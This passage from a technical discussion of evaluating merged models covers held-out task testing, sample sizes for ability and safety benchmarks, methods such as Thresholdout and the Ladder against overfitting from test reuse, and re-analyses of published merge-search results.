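The fall in average score from seen to unseen tasks can be misleading on its own. *Label-Free Cross-Task LoRA Merging with Null-Space Compression* (2026) compares a new merging method with older ones on ten vision tasks that the experts covered and ten that they didn't. The new method led plain task arithmetic by 12.7 points on the seen tasks (95.1% to 82.4%) and by 10.3 on the unseen ones (87.1% to 76.8%). But its average fell by 8.0 points between the two sets, while that of task arithmetic fell by only 5.6, so the fall alone would suggest that task arithmetic generalises better.

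Held-out tasks can also be easier than the seen ones. In *Not All Task Vectors Need Equal Rank* (2026), the baseline method scored 64.17% on eight seen tasks and 74.86% on four unseen ones. The new method scored 64.64% and 75.94%, so its lead grew from 0.47 to 1.08 points. Its score was 11 points higher on the unseen tasks, but that isn't evidence of good generalisation, because the baseline's rose almost as much.

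A merged model's lead can shrink on a held-out test for reasons other than overfitting. If the baseline already scores 96%, no merge can beat it by six points. The experts may also have less to contribute to a new task, whatever the merge weights. Testing on both new questions and new tasks therefore helps show where the lead was lost. Suppose the winner leads the uniform average by six points on the search set, by four on new questions from the same tasks, and by one on other tasks. About two points of the original lead came from luck with the particular questions, and about three more were specific to the chosen tasks. A developer who tested only on other tasks would see a five-point drop and could not separate the two causes.

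The baseline must not depend on search scores either. A developer who tries five standard recipes and keeps the best on the search set has run a small search, so that baseline's score will also be slightly too high. The original model is also worth including, since comparison with the uniform average shows what the search added but not whether merging was worthwhile. *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization* (2024) names three baselines that merging papers often neglect: the original pretrained model, models trained on each task separately, and one model trained on all the experts' data together.

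### Leaving out one task at a time

The result of a test on one held-out task depends on which task the developer chose. In leave-one-task-out testing, the developer repeats the whole procedure once for each task, leaving that task out, and tests the resulting model on it.

Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace*, the earlier version of their work, applied this to eight image tasks. They merged seven experts, tested the merge on the eighth task, and averaged over the eight choices. Their method computes the merge from a formula and tunes one scaling number on validation data, so this is a test of merging and not of a search over many weights. They compared it with an older merging method on three sizes of image model. The held-in scores in the table come from merges of all eight experts:

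| Image model | Original model | Older method: held-in | New method: held-in | Older method: held-out | New method: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.3% | 85.9% | 88.4% | 49.9% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.3% | 89.0% | 91.8% | 54.7% | 55.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.7% | 93.0% | 94.8% | 65.9% | 66.4% |

The new method still led on the held-out tasks, but its lead shrank from 2.5 to 1.4 points on the smallest model and from 1.8 to 0.5 on the largest. On ViT-B/16, merging seven experts with the older method made the model slightly worse than the original at the held-out eighth task, and the new method improved on the original by only 0.2 points.

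In the extended paper, Li and colleagues repeated the test with 14 and 20 tasks, but this time they reused scaling numbers chosen with all the tasks present. The held-out task had therefore influenced the merge, though only through one number. Even so, with 14 tasks the merges averaged 52.3%, below the original model's 57.2%. With 20 tasks the merges scored 56.5% and the original model 56.1%.

In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used leave-one-task-out testing on a formula that predicts how well two models will merge. They merged all 190 pairs of 20 image experts. For each of the 20 tasks, they set aside the 19 pairs that included it and fitted the formula to the other 171. A random split of the pairs would have been too lenient, because tasks in the test pairs would also have appeared in the fitting pairs. On ViT-B/16, the correlation between predicted and actual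 results averaged 0.661 on the fitting pairs and 0.544 on the pairs set aside. Overfitting is probably only part of the cause, because the 19 test pairs all share a task and their results may therefore vary less, which by itself lowers a correlation.

For a search over merge weights, the scheme requires T separate searches and produces T different merged models, none of which the developer will release. The average score therefore describes the search procedure, and the released model still needs its own held-out test.

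The developer also has to decide whether the expert for the left-out task stays in the merge. If it stays and only the fitness function excludes the task, the test shows whether the search preserves an ability it doesn't score. Removing the expert too, as Li and colleagues did, tests transfer to a task for which the merge has no expert. The two versions can give very different results, as the gap between 88.4% and 51.3% in the table suggests.

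### How close a held-out task may be

The per-task results in Li and colleagues' extended paper show how a related expert can affect the average. Two of the eight tasks involve recognising digits, handwritten ones in MNIST and house numbers in SVHN. When Li and colleagues left out MNIST but kept the SVHN expert, the merged model scored 86.7% on MNIST. When they left out SVHN but kept the MNIST expert, it scored 55.5% on SVHN. The other six tasks averaged 41.9%.

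The digit tasks may be easier, so these scores alone don't prove that the related expert helped. The results across all eight tasks are better evidence, with the merges averaging 49.2% and the original model 48.3%, a gain of about seven points when summed over the tasks. If the two digit tasks together gained more than that, the merges must have been worse than the original model, on average, at the other six.

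Changing the held-out tasks does not necessarily solve this problem. *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model* (2026) reports one test with EuroSAT and MNIST held out and another with RESISC45 and SVHN held out. EuroSAT and RESISC45 both consist of images taken from above. In the standard eight-task benchmark, holding out either pair leaves a closely related task for each held-out task among the experts. The paper includes a larger test with 20 seen and 10 unseen tasks.

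How different a held-out task should be depends on the claim. MNIST is a fair test of whether a merged model can read digits in a new style, but a poor test of whether it can do unfamiliar work. To test the broader claim, a developer should leave out related tasks as a group, together with their experts. It is also useful to remove the most closely related expert and see how far the held-out score drops.

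*Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization* deliberately uses tasks at an intermediate distance. Each task combines a category with a style, such as sketches of fruit, and the test uses combinations that no expert was trained on, so a merge can succeed only by joining what different experts learned. Lists of harmful requests also need to be checked for overlap, because if two lists draw on the same collection, holding one out tests little more than new questions from the other would.

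### How many prompts

Suppose the uniform average complies with 5% of harmful requests and the winner with 10%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect such a difference. In slightly simplified notation it is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · V / δ².

Here δ is the difference to detect, 0.05, and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a prompt. Setting z₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

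If each model answers its own random sample of prompts, the comparison is unpaired and V is the sum of the two variances, or 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.1375. The formula then gives 432 prompts per model. A common variant, which calculates the false-alarm threshold from the average of the two rates, gives 435. With only 100 prompts per model, the test would miss the doubling about 73% of the time. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% would take about 2,200 prompts per model.

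In a paired comparison, both models answer the same prompts and the developer analyses the difference on each one. The variance becomes

V = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. Prompts on which both comply or both refuse contribute no difference, so less noise hides the real effect. For the same rise from 5% to 10%, the number of prompts depends on the overlap:

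| Both comply | Only the baseline complies | Only the winner complies | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent) | 4.5% | 9.5% | 432 |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 307 |
| 4% | 1% | 6% | 212 |
| 5% | 0% | 5% | 150 |

Merges of the same experts are closely related models, so a large overlap is likely, which helps when a standard test is small. HarmBench, one of the safety tests that Li and colleagues used, has 410 prompts in their version. Half of it is 205 prompts, far too few for the unpaired comparison but almost the 212 needed for a paired one with an overlap of 4%. With 212 prompts, the two models would disagree on only about 15. Only the winner would comply on roughly 13 of these, and only the baseline on the other two. With counts this small, an exact test is safer than a normal approximation.

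Sometimes the winner complies with none of the requests. If its true attack success rate were 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 independent prompts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. No failures in 300 prompts therefore gives an upper bound of about 1% on the rate, with 95% confidence. A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 prompts. These bounds are weaker if the judge misses compliant replies. If it misses one in five, the bound from 300 prompts rises to about 1.25%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues on calibrating a judge for this purpose.

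The calculations also assume that the prompts are independent. If the 300 prompts are ten rewordings each of 30 requests, and all rewordings of a request succeed or fail together, the developer has only 30 independent observations. If none of them fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%. To estimate uncertainty for such data, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. In Miller's data from Anthropic models, accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on DROP.

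Differences in ability are often smaller than five points, and detecting them takes more questions. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a paired comparison needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference with 80% power. Detecting a one-point difference would take nine times as many, about 8,700. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant.

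When a model's answers vary randomly, asking each question several times also helps. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. He advises against making the model's answers less random just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the variance between questions.

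### How many tasks

More prompts make the result for each task more precise, but they don't show how much results differ between tasks. If a developer tests m questions on each of T tasks, the variance of the winner's average lead is

(τ² + σ²/m) / T,

where τ² is the variance of the true lead between tasks and σ² is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on single questions. Increasing m reduces only the second term. With two tasks, even unlimited questions leave an uncertainty of τ²/2, and two results are too few to estimate τ.

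Suppose the winner leads by one point on one held-out task and by three on the other. Its average lead is two points, with a standard deviation of 1.4. A 95% confidence interval for the average lead over similar tasks runs from −10.7 to 14.7 points, because with only two values the usual multiplier of about 2 becomes 12.7. With the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from −0.3 to 4.3 points for four tasks and from 0.8 to 3.2 points for eight.

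Some published tests hold out only two tasks. Khalifa and colleagues did this in their search over 16 models, and *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model* does it in its two smaller tests.

*Not All Task Vectors Need Equal Rank* tests its new method on four unseen tasks, and the method beat its baseline on all of them. If each result were a coin toss, four wins out of four would happen one time in 16. The method also won on all four tasks with a larger image model, which adds evidence about the method but not about other tasks. Leave-one-task-out testing gives more results, although they are not fully independent. With eight tasks, any two merges share six experts, so an interval that treats the eight scores as separate experiments may be too narrow.

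## What happens when the held-out tests are used again

A developer who follows the order of work above runs the held-out test once, after freezing the winner. Suppose the winner does badly, so the developer drops one expert, runs the search again and tests the new winner on the same held-out questions. The developer searched again only because the first model failed on those questions, so the questions have become part of the search. The score the developer finally accepts will tend to be too high, because the developer stopped after seeing a high score.

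Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write this dependence as

fₜ = A(f₁, R₁, …, fₜ₋₁, Rₜ₋₁),

where fₜ is the model at attempt t, Rₜ is its reported result, and A is whatever procedure the analyst uses to choose the next model. If A ignores the results, the k models form a fixed list, and the largest error among their scores on n questions grows only as √(log k / n). If A uses the results, the error can grow as √(k/n), which is far faster.

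### Combining lucky guesses

Blum and Hardt demonstrate the faster growth with an analyst who knows nothing about the subject and sees only scores. The analyst submits random answers to a yes/no test, keeps the lists that score above half, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Suppose the correct answers to five questions are yes, no, yes, yes, no:

| Answers | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
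|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | yes | no | no | yes | yes | 3/5 |
| List B | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3/5 |
| List C | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 3/5 |
| List D | no | yes | no | yes | no | 2/5 |
| List E | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 1/5 |
| Majority of A, B and C | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 4/5 |

Each list the analyst keeps agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. On new questions, the combined list would still be right only half the time.

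The gain is easy to estimate for a test of 1,000 questions. A random list that scores above half does so by 1.3 points on average, and about half of all lists qualify. A normal approximation then gives these scores, all for guesses with a true accuracy of 50%:

| Lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 53.1% | 53.6% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 57.1% |
| 400 | 54.7% | 63.9% |

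Quadrupling the number of submissions roughly doubles the majority vote's false gain, as √(k/n) implies, while the best single list hardly improves. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) later proved that the vote's false gain grows at this rate for k up to n.

A developer who averages the parameters of the three merges that did best on a held-out test is doing something similar. The false gain is probably smaller, because averaging parameters is not a vote on each question, but the developer has still chosen those merges partly for their luck on the test's questions.

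Ordinary analysis can cause this kind of overfitting without an attack. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated a common way of building a classifier in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets and combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets. The held-out score did not reveal the overfitting because the analyst had already used the held-out set to check the attributes one by one. Cross-validation, which rotates the roles of the two sets, would have failed for the same reason.

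### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, places a program between the analyst and the held-out set. The analyst can use the training set freely. In a merge search, the search set takes that role. For each model that the analyst submits, the program does the following:

1. It computes the model's score on the search set and on the held-out set.
2. It compares the gap between the two scores with a threshold T, to which it has added random noise.
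3. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, it returns the search-set score.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, it returns the held-out score plus fresh noise, and deducts one from a budget B.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

(In their introduction, Dwork and colleagues describe the answer in step 4 as the training score plus noise, but their algorithm and proof use the held-out score.)

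Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a merge scores 74% on the search set and 72% on the held-out set, the developer receives the answer 74% and learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If the scores are 79% and 71%, the developer receives an answer near 71%, and the budget falls by one. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a dataset without revealing much about any single record. Here the noise keeps the answers from depending much on any single held-out question.

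The guarantee covers k queries, however the analyst chooses them. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true score until the analyst has submitted B models whose search-set scores are wrong by more than τ/2. The number of held-out questions must be at least of the order

(ln(k/β) / τ²) · min{B, √(B · ln(ln(k/β)/τ))}.

The number of queries, k, appears only inside logarithms, so it can be exponential in n as long as few of the queries overfit. The guarantee does not require unbiased search-set scores, so it holds even after a search has overfitted badly, but each badly overfitted winner uses up some of the budget.

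The theorem's explicit conditions require about 55 million held-out questions for 100 queries, a budget of 10, an error of 5 points and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. In their simulation, they chose a threshold of 4 points and much less noise, and 10,000 held-out examples were enough to prevent the false 63%. The reported accuracy could still be wrong by up to 4 points, which is more than many merges gain from a search.

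### The Ladder and its successor

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where entrants mainly want to know whether they have beaten the best score so far. Scoring every entry accurately is much harder. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can do it for many more than n² adaptively chosen models. The Ladder avoids this limit by publishing a new score only when an entry beats the published best by more than a margin η. It rounds each new score to the nearest multiple of η and repeats the old score for all other entries.

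Here is the Ladder with a margin of 2 points on seven successive merges:

| Merge | Held-out score | Needed to exceed | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.3% | – | 62% |
| 2 | 63.5% | 64% | 62% |
| 3 | 64.7% | 64% | 64% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 66% | 64% |
| 5 | 65.8% | 66% | 64% |
| 6 | 67.1% | 66% | 68% |
| 7 | 69.4% | 70% | 68% |

The developer sees three different numbers instead of seven. Merge 4 is much worse than merge 5, but both get the same reply, so the developer can't use the difference between them to fit the questions. Merge 7 may be a real two-point improvement over merge 6, but the developer does not find out.

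The guarantee concerns the leaderboard error, which is the largest gap at any stage between the published score and the true score of the best model so far. For a suitable margin, Blum and Hardt prove that this error is, with high probability, at most of the order

log^{1/3}(kn) / n^{1/3}.

In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) quote the original theorem incorrectly, with log(k)^{2/3} in the numerator.

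The proof resembles the grid bound for merge weights. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and each new record must beat the last by the margin η, so there can be at most about 1/η records. All other replies repeat the previous one. This limits the number of reply histories, and each history determines a given analyst's next model. The union bound then covers every model the analyst could reach. For 50 submissions and a margin of 5 points, the explicit bound requires about 37,000 questions to keep the error within 10 points with 95% confidence, compared with 380 for a list of 50 models fixed in advance.

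Choosing a margin ahead of time is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it from the data. A new model must beat the old best by one standard error of the difference between the two models on the same questions. This suits merges, which tend to give similar answers and so need only a small margin. If two merges differ in correctness on 60 of 1,000 questions, the margin is about 0.8 points. Blum and Hardt used this version to rerun a photo-quality prediction competition with 1,785 submissions, and the ranking hardly changed. They call their use of a significance test a heuristic, because repeated adaptive testing violates the test's assumptions.

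The Ladder has a weakness that Hardt exploited in 2017. The majority attack normally runs out of feedback because random guesses soon stop beating the record. But an analyst who knows the answers to some easy questions can get a few more of them right with each submission. Every submission then clears the margin, and its score also reveals how well the guesses on the hard questions did. Hardt proved that no method can get its error below the order of n^(−1/3) if the scores it publishes stay close to the measured ones. His Shaky Ladder therefore adds noise to both the comparison and the published score, which lowers the error to about n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithms. In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n (3 points for 10,000 questions, 9.5 points for 1,000) neutralised most of the attack.

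### Why reuse has done little harm in practice

Two studies from 2019 found little damage from reusing popular benchmarks, which would have become useless long ago if the √(k/n) bound described ordinary practice. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks by repeating the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet. But the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one (1.7 for CIFAR-10). If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, later gains should have been smaller on the new ones. The more likely cause of the fall in accuracy is that the new images were slightly harder.

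*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of harder questions by using 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle splits each test set in two, shows entrants their scores on one part, and ranks them at the end by the other. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between scores on the two parts was within 2 points, and it was positive about as often as negative. In two of the four largest competitions, the top tenth of entries showed deviations, but only of about one point and in opposite directions. One competition had received 35,000 submissions.

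Five competitions in this study were exceptions with larger gaps, and all of them had either very small test sets or a split that was not properly random. One had a public test of 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 examples from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting from reuse, though they want broader evidence before recommending it firmly. The safety test HarmBench is far smaller, with 410 prompts.

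Blum and Hardt offer one explanation for the benign results. If analysts only check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best, they are in effect running the Ladder by hand. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives another. Image classifiers make many of the same mistakes, so testing another one reveals less about the test set than testing an unrelated model would.

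Feldman and colleagues also account for the number of classes, m. Their upper bound on the bias after k queries to a test set of n examples is about √(k/(nm)) for moderate k, so an attacker needs roughly m times as many queries for the same false gain. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images. Their best attack on it used a good classifier to narrow each image down to its two most likely labels, and still gained only about 3% after 5,000 queries.

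### Do these reasons hold for automated searches?

The Ladder explanation mostly fails if a search uses the held-out scores. CMA-ES ranks every candidate in a batch, so even a difference of a tenth of a point can affect the search. The greedy soup is in effect a Ladder with no margin. A script that reruns the search with different experts and settings and keeps whatever scores best on the held-out test has the same flaw, and it can make far more attempts than a person would.

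Similarity between candidates should help merges more than it helped image classifiers, because all the candidates come from the same experts. Having few merge weights also helps, because the majority attack requires the freedom to submit any list of answers, and a merge with six weights cannot produce most such lists. The grid bound therefore still applies if the developer searches a hundred times on the same questions, but not if the developer changes the experts in response to the results.

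Having many classes protects some tests more than others. A mathematics problem with a numerical answer has many possible wrong answers, while a multiple-choice question has perhaps three. On a safety test, the team usually knows in advance that the desired outcome is a refusal, so there are no hidden labels to protect. But the team doesn't know which prompts a merge will fail on, and repeated testing lets it find a merge that happens to fail on prompts outside the test instead.

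For ability tests, occasional reuse is therefore probably a small problem. Suppose a developer runs ten searches, tests each winner on the same 1,000 held-out questions and keeps the best. If the winners are equally good, with a true score of 70% and errors correlated at 0.9, the final score will be about 0.7 points too high. That error is tolerable when the claimed gain is five points, but not when it is one point.

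### Merges on public leaderboards

Merged models once made up a large share of the entries on public leaderboards for open language models. Anyone could download several top entries, merge them and submit the result. Entrants who did this were choosing experts by their leaderboard scores, which were partly luck. A merge that answers much as its experts do inherits some of that luck, even before its maker tunes any weights. If others then merge the best of these merges, each generation adds another round of selection on the same questions.

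Limits on submissions do little against this when the questions are public, because an entrant can score thousands of candidates privately and submit only the best one, so the operator sees k = 1. The Ladder and Thresholdout fail for the same reason, since both work by restricting what the analyst learns. Kaggle's record offers little reassurance here, because its entrants did not have the answers. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) presents the critics' wider worry that researchers overfit to benchmarks over time by building models that exploit quirks in the data. Measuring how much of the merges' lead was real would require scoring the same models on new questions, as researchers did for ImageNet.

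### When a merge fails a safety test

The same thing happens when a team rejects a merge on a held-out safety test and searches again. Suppose the test has 200 harmful requests, and a merge passes if it complies with at most four. A merge with a true attack success rate of 5% passes with a probability of 2.6%. If every merge that the search produces has this rate, and the results are independent, the chance that one of them eventually passes rises with the number of attempts:

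| Attempts | Pass mark: at most 4 of 200 | Pass mark: at most 2 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 24% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 55% | 6.8% |

Results for similar merges on the same prompts will be correlated, which lowers the figures for repeated attempts. But a team that learns which requests caused the failures can raise them by choosing its next merge to do well on those requests.

The team can start by limiting what it learns from the held-out set. Dwork and colleagues describe a method called SparseValidate, which answers each query about the set with only a yes or no. It stops after a fixed number of queries, or earlier if one of the two answers has come up too often. Its guarantee depends on the number of possible histories of answers. For a team that stops at the first pass, the only possible history before that pass is an unbroken row of failures. The held-out prompts therefore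 cannot affect which merges the team tries, and the merges can be treated as a list fixed in advance. The chance that an unsafe merge passes is then at most the sum of the chances for each attempt. With ten attempts and a true rate of 5%, that is at most 26% for the first pass mark and 2.3% for the second.

This holds only if the team sees neither the score nor the failed requests. If the team wants to read the failures, it should move those prompts to the search set and write new ones for the held-out test.

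The stricter pass mark rejects more good merges. A good merge with a true rate of 1% passes the first mark 95% of the time but the second only 68% of the time. Using fresh prompts for every attempt stops the team from fitting particular prompts, but ten unsafe merges still have ten chances to pass by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is still 24%.

Extra prompts are more useful as a second, sealed set of 200, which the team runs only on a merge that has passed the first set. If both sets use the first pass mark, the chance that an unsafe merge gets through within ten attempts falls from 24% to about 0.6%, while a good merge passes both sets 90% of the time. If a merge fails on the sealed set, the team needs a new sealed set before it tries again.

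Thresholdout and the Ladder are less useful for safety tests of this size. With 200 prompts, the noise that protected the leaderboard in Hardt's simulations would have a standard deviation of 21 points, which would hide the difference between attack success rates of 1% and 5%.

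## Whether searched merges keep their gains on other tasks

Khalifa and colleagues ran four searches over the same 16 models, each with a different set of held-in tasks. They compared the best merge from each search with simpler merges on the held-in tasks and on two held-out tests, MT-Bench (conversation) and LBPP (coding).

### Four searches over the same 16 models

Half of the models were trained by supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers, and half by preference optimisation, which steers a model towards answers people prefer. The first group was mostly better at coding, and the second at conversation and following instructions. For the two-task searches, Khalifa and colleagues looked for pairs of tasks where models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Scores on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, had a rank correlation of −0.35 with scores on IFEval,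 which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The other held-in tasks were MUSR (multi-step reasoning), MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school-level maths word problems).

| Held-in tasks | Held-in average: uniform | Held-in average: searched | MT-Bench (of 10): uniform | MT-Bench (of 10): searched | LBPP: uniform | LBPP: searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
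| MBPP, IFEval | 66.0 | 68.0 | 8.13 | 8.07 | 29.8% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, MUSR | 42.7 | 44.4 | 8.17 | 8.27 | 31.7% | 30.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, IFEval | 50.9 | 52.1 | 8.19 | 8.15 | 29.2% | 31.1% |
| MBPP, IFEval, GSM8K | 70.0 | 72.1 | 8.24 | 8.21 | 32.3% | 33.5% |

The searched merges beat the uniform average by 1.2 to 2.1 points on the held-in tasks. Of the four, three did better on LBPP and three did slightly worse on MT-Bench. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the search reduced conflicts between held-in tasks without sacrificing performance on held-out ones.

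The held-in scores almost certainly come from the same questions used to choose the winner. The paper describes no separate split, and its compute estimate implies that each candidate was tested on about 505 MBPP questions and 545 IFEval questions. The published scores are consistent with the standard test sets, which have 500 questions for MBPP and 541 for IFEval. The held-in leads therefore include selection bias.

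That bias could be large compared with the leads. For tests of this size, the average of the MBPP and IFEval scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If all 50 candidates were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the best would still lead by about 1.0 points on average. At a correlation of 0.6, it would lead by about 2.0 points, as much as the published lead. Winning all four comparisons isn't evidence against this bias, because a search that keeps the best of 50 candidates will nearly always beat a fixed baseline on the questions used in the search. The rise in fitness during the searches isn't evidence against it either, because every candidate answered the same questions and overfitting to them would produce the same rise.

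The held-out results don't have this bias, but they are noisy. All the published LBPP scores are consistent with a test of 161 problems. The searched merge solved four more problems than the uniform average in the first search, two fewer in the second, three more in the third and two more in the fourth.

The uniform average gives a rough idea of the noise. It combines the same 16 models in equal parts every time, so its scores should not depend on which tasks are held in. Yet it solved from 47 to 52 LBPP problems, and its MT-Bench score varied from 8.13 to 8.24. On both tests, the searched merges never differed from it by more than the width of these ranges. Its held-in scores also varied. On IFEval, it scored 70.1% in the two-task comparisons and 68.2% in the three-task one. Using the higher figure would shrink the three-task search's lead from 2.1 points to about 1.5.

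The two held-out tests, LBPP and MT-Bench, are fairly close to the held-in tasks. LBPP tests coding, as MBPP does, and the models trained on preferences tended to do better on both IFEval and MT-Bench. The search on MMLU-Pro and IFEval gives the best evidence of whether gains carry over to LBPP, because its fitness function included no coding task. The merge it chose solved 50 LBPP problems, compared with 47 for the uniform average.

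Khalifa and colleagues could easily have gathered more held-out evidence. They had five tests for use in the fitness function, and each search used only two or three. Testing the model chosen by the first search on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and MUSR would have raised the number of held-out tasks from two to five.

A simpler merge did about as well as the searched merge on the two tests used, LBPP and MT-Bench. It averages only the best single model for each held-in task, so it requires no search over weights. In all three two-task comparisons, its LBPP score matched the searched merge's. Its MT-Bench score was 0.31 higher in the first comparison, 0.39 lower in the second and 0.02 lower in the third.

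The paper also gives an average over all tasks, and the searched merge scores higher on it every time. This average mostly measures held-in performance, because at least half of its tasks are held-in and MT-Bench is scored out of ten while the other tests are scored as percentages. Losing a full point on MT-Bench would be a serious decline, but it would lower the four-task average by only a quarter of a point.

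The four searches are good evidence against a collapse in coding or conversation, but they can't exclude a loss of a few points. If two merges give different results on 16 of 161 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their scores extends about five points either way. Khalifa and colleagues also ran only one search per set of tasks, so their results don't show how much the winning merge would change in a repeated search.

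### Japanese mathematics and other Japanese tests

Akiba and colleagues separated the search from the test more carefully. They split the official GSM8K test set, using MGSM, an existing translation of the first 250 problems, as the final test and the other 1,069 problems for the search. On MGSM, the searched merge scored 52.0% and the unsearched one 35.2%. That difference is nearly four standard errors, even without the extra precision of a paired comparison, so the improvement clearly carried over to new questions of the same kind.

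On nine Japanese tests that cover many skills, the searched merge averaged 70.5, compared with 66.1 for the Japanese expert, the best of the three original models. But one of the nine tests is MGSM again with different prompts, on which the expert scored 29.6 and the merge 50.0. Without that test, the expert averages 70.6 and the merge 73.1, so the gain falls from 4.4 points to 2.5.

That remaining gain comes from two question-answering tests. The score rose from 73.9 to 89.5 on JSQuAD, a reading test, and from 68.0 to 77.7 on JAQKET, a quiz. Both new scores are higher than those of all three experts. The merge lost about 0.9 points on average on the other six tests. Its largest loss was on JNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where its score fell from 72.1 to 65.7.

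The gain in the overall average disappeared when Akiba and colleagues changed the search slightly. They wanted to know whether unsuitable experts would disrupt it, so they added up to eight models for other languages or for biomedicine. With so many models they had to normalise the merge weights. In the original search the weights had added up to nearly 2, which amplified the experts' changes. The table includes a run with normalised weights and no extra models:

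| Model | Maths test | Average of nine Japanese tests |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese expert | 9.6% | 66.1 |
| Unsearched merge | 35.2% | 66.3 |
| Original search | 52.0% | 70.5 |
| Search with normalised weights | 50.0% | 65.9 |
| … and 1 irrelevant model | 46.8% | 64.2 |
| … and 2 irrelevant models | 46.8% | 64.1 |
| … and 4 irrelevant models | 48.4% | 64.0 |
| … and 8 irrelevant models | 40.8% | 65.8 |

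All five searches with normalised weights beat the unsearched merge on the maths test, by 5.6 to 14.8 points, but did slightly worse than it on the nine Japanese tests, even though those include a maths test. The first of the five used the same three experts and search problems as the original search, and its maths score was only two points lower. A search for mathematical ability therefore does not reliably improve other Japanese skills. The original search's larger total weight may explain its gains on other tasks, but with one run per setting, chance differences between searches could too.

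Larger models gave similar results. Akiba and colleagues repeated the original search with two 13-billion-parameter experts, one for Japanese and one for mathematics. The merge scored 31.2% on the maths test, compared with 13.2% for the better expert. Its average on the nine Japanese tests was 59.7, slightly below the Japanese expert's 60.2.

A search for a model that answers questions about images had a better outcome. The search rated candidate merges on questions from one Japanese collection. The final tests were 500 other questions from that collection and a new set of 50 questions about 42 images, mostly of Japanese subjects. The score measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. On the 500 questions, the searched merge scored 19.7 and the best merge made without search scored 16.0. On the new set, they scored 51.2 and 46.5. The searched merge's lead was no smaller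 on the new set, though 50 questions is a small sample.

In each of these three projects, Akiba and colleagues also tried a longer search, which took the searched merge and stacked some of its layers with layers from one of the original models. The result is no longer a merged model in the strict sense, but it shows what further optimisation for the same task can do:

| Project | Test from the search's own collection: merge → longer search | Broader test: merge → longer search |
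|---|---|---|
| Japanese maths, 7 billion parameters | 52.0 → 55.2 | 70.5 → 66.2 |
| Japanese maths, 13 billion parameters | 31.2 → 34.0 | 59.7 → 60.4 |
| Questions about images | 19.7 → 20.4 | 51.2 → 47.6 |

The longer search improved the first kind of score in all three cases, but the broader score fell in two of them. The maths score of 55.2% may also be a little too high, because the researchers tried different pairs and orders of models for the stacking and reported the best results, so the 250 test problems were part of the selection.

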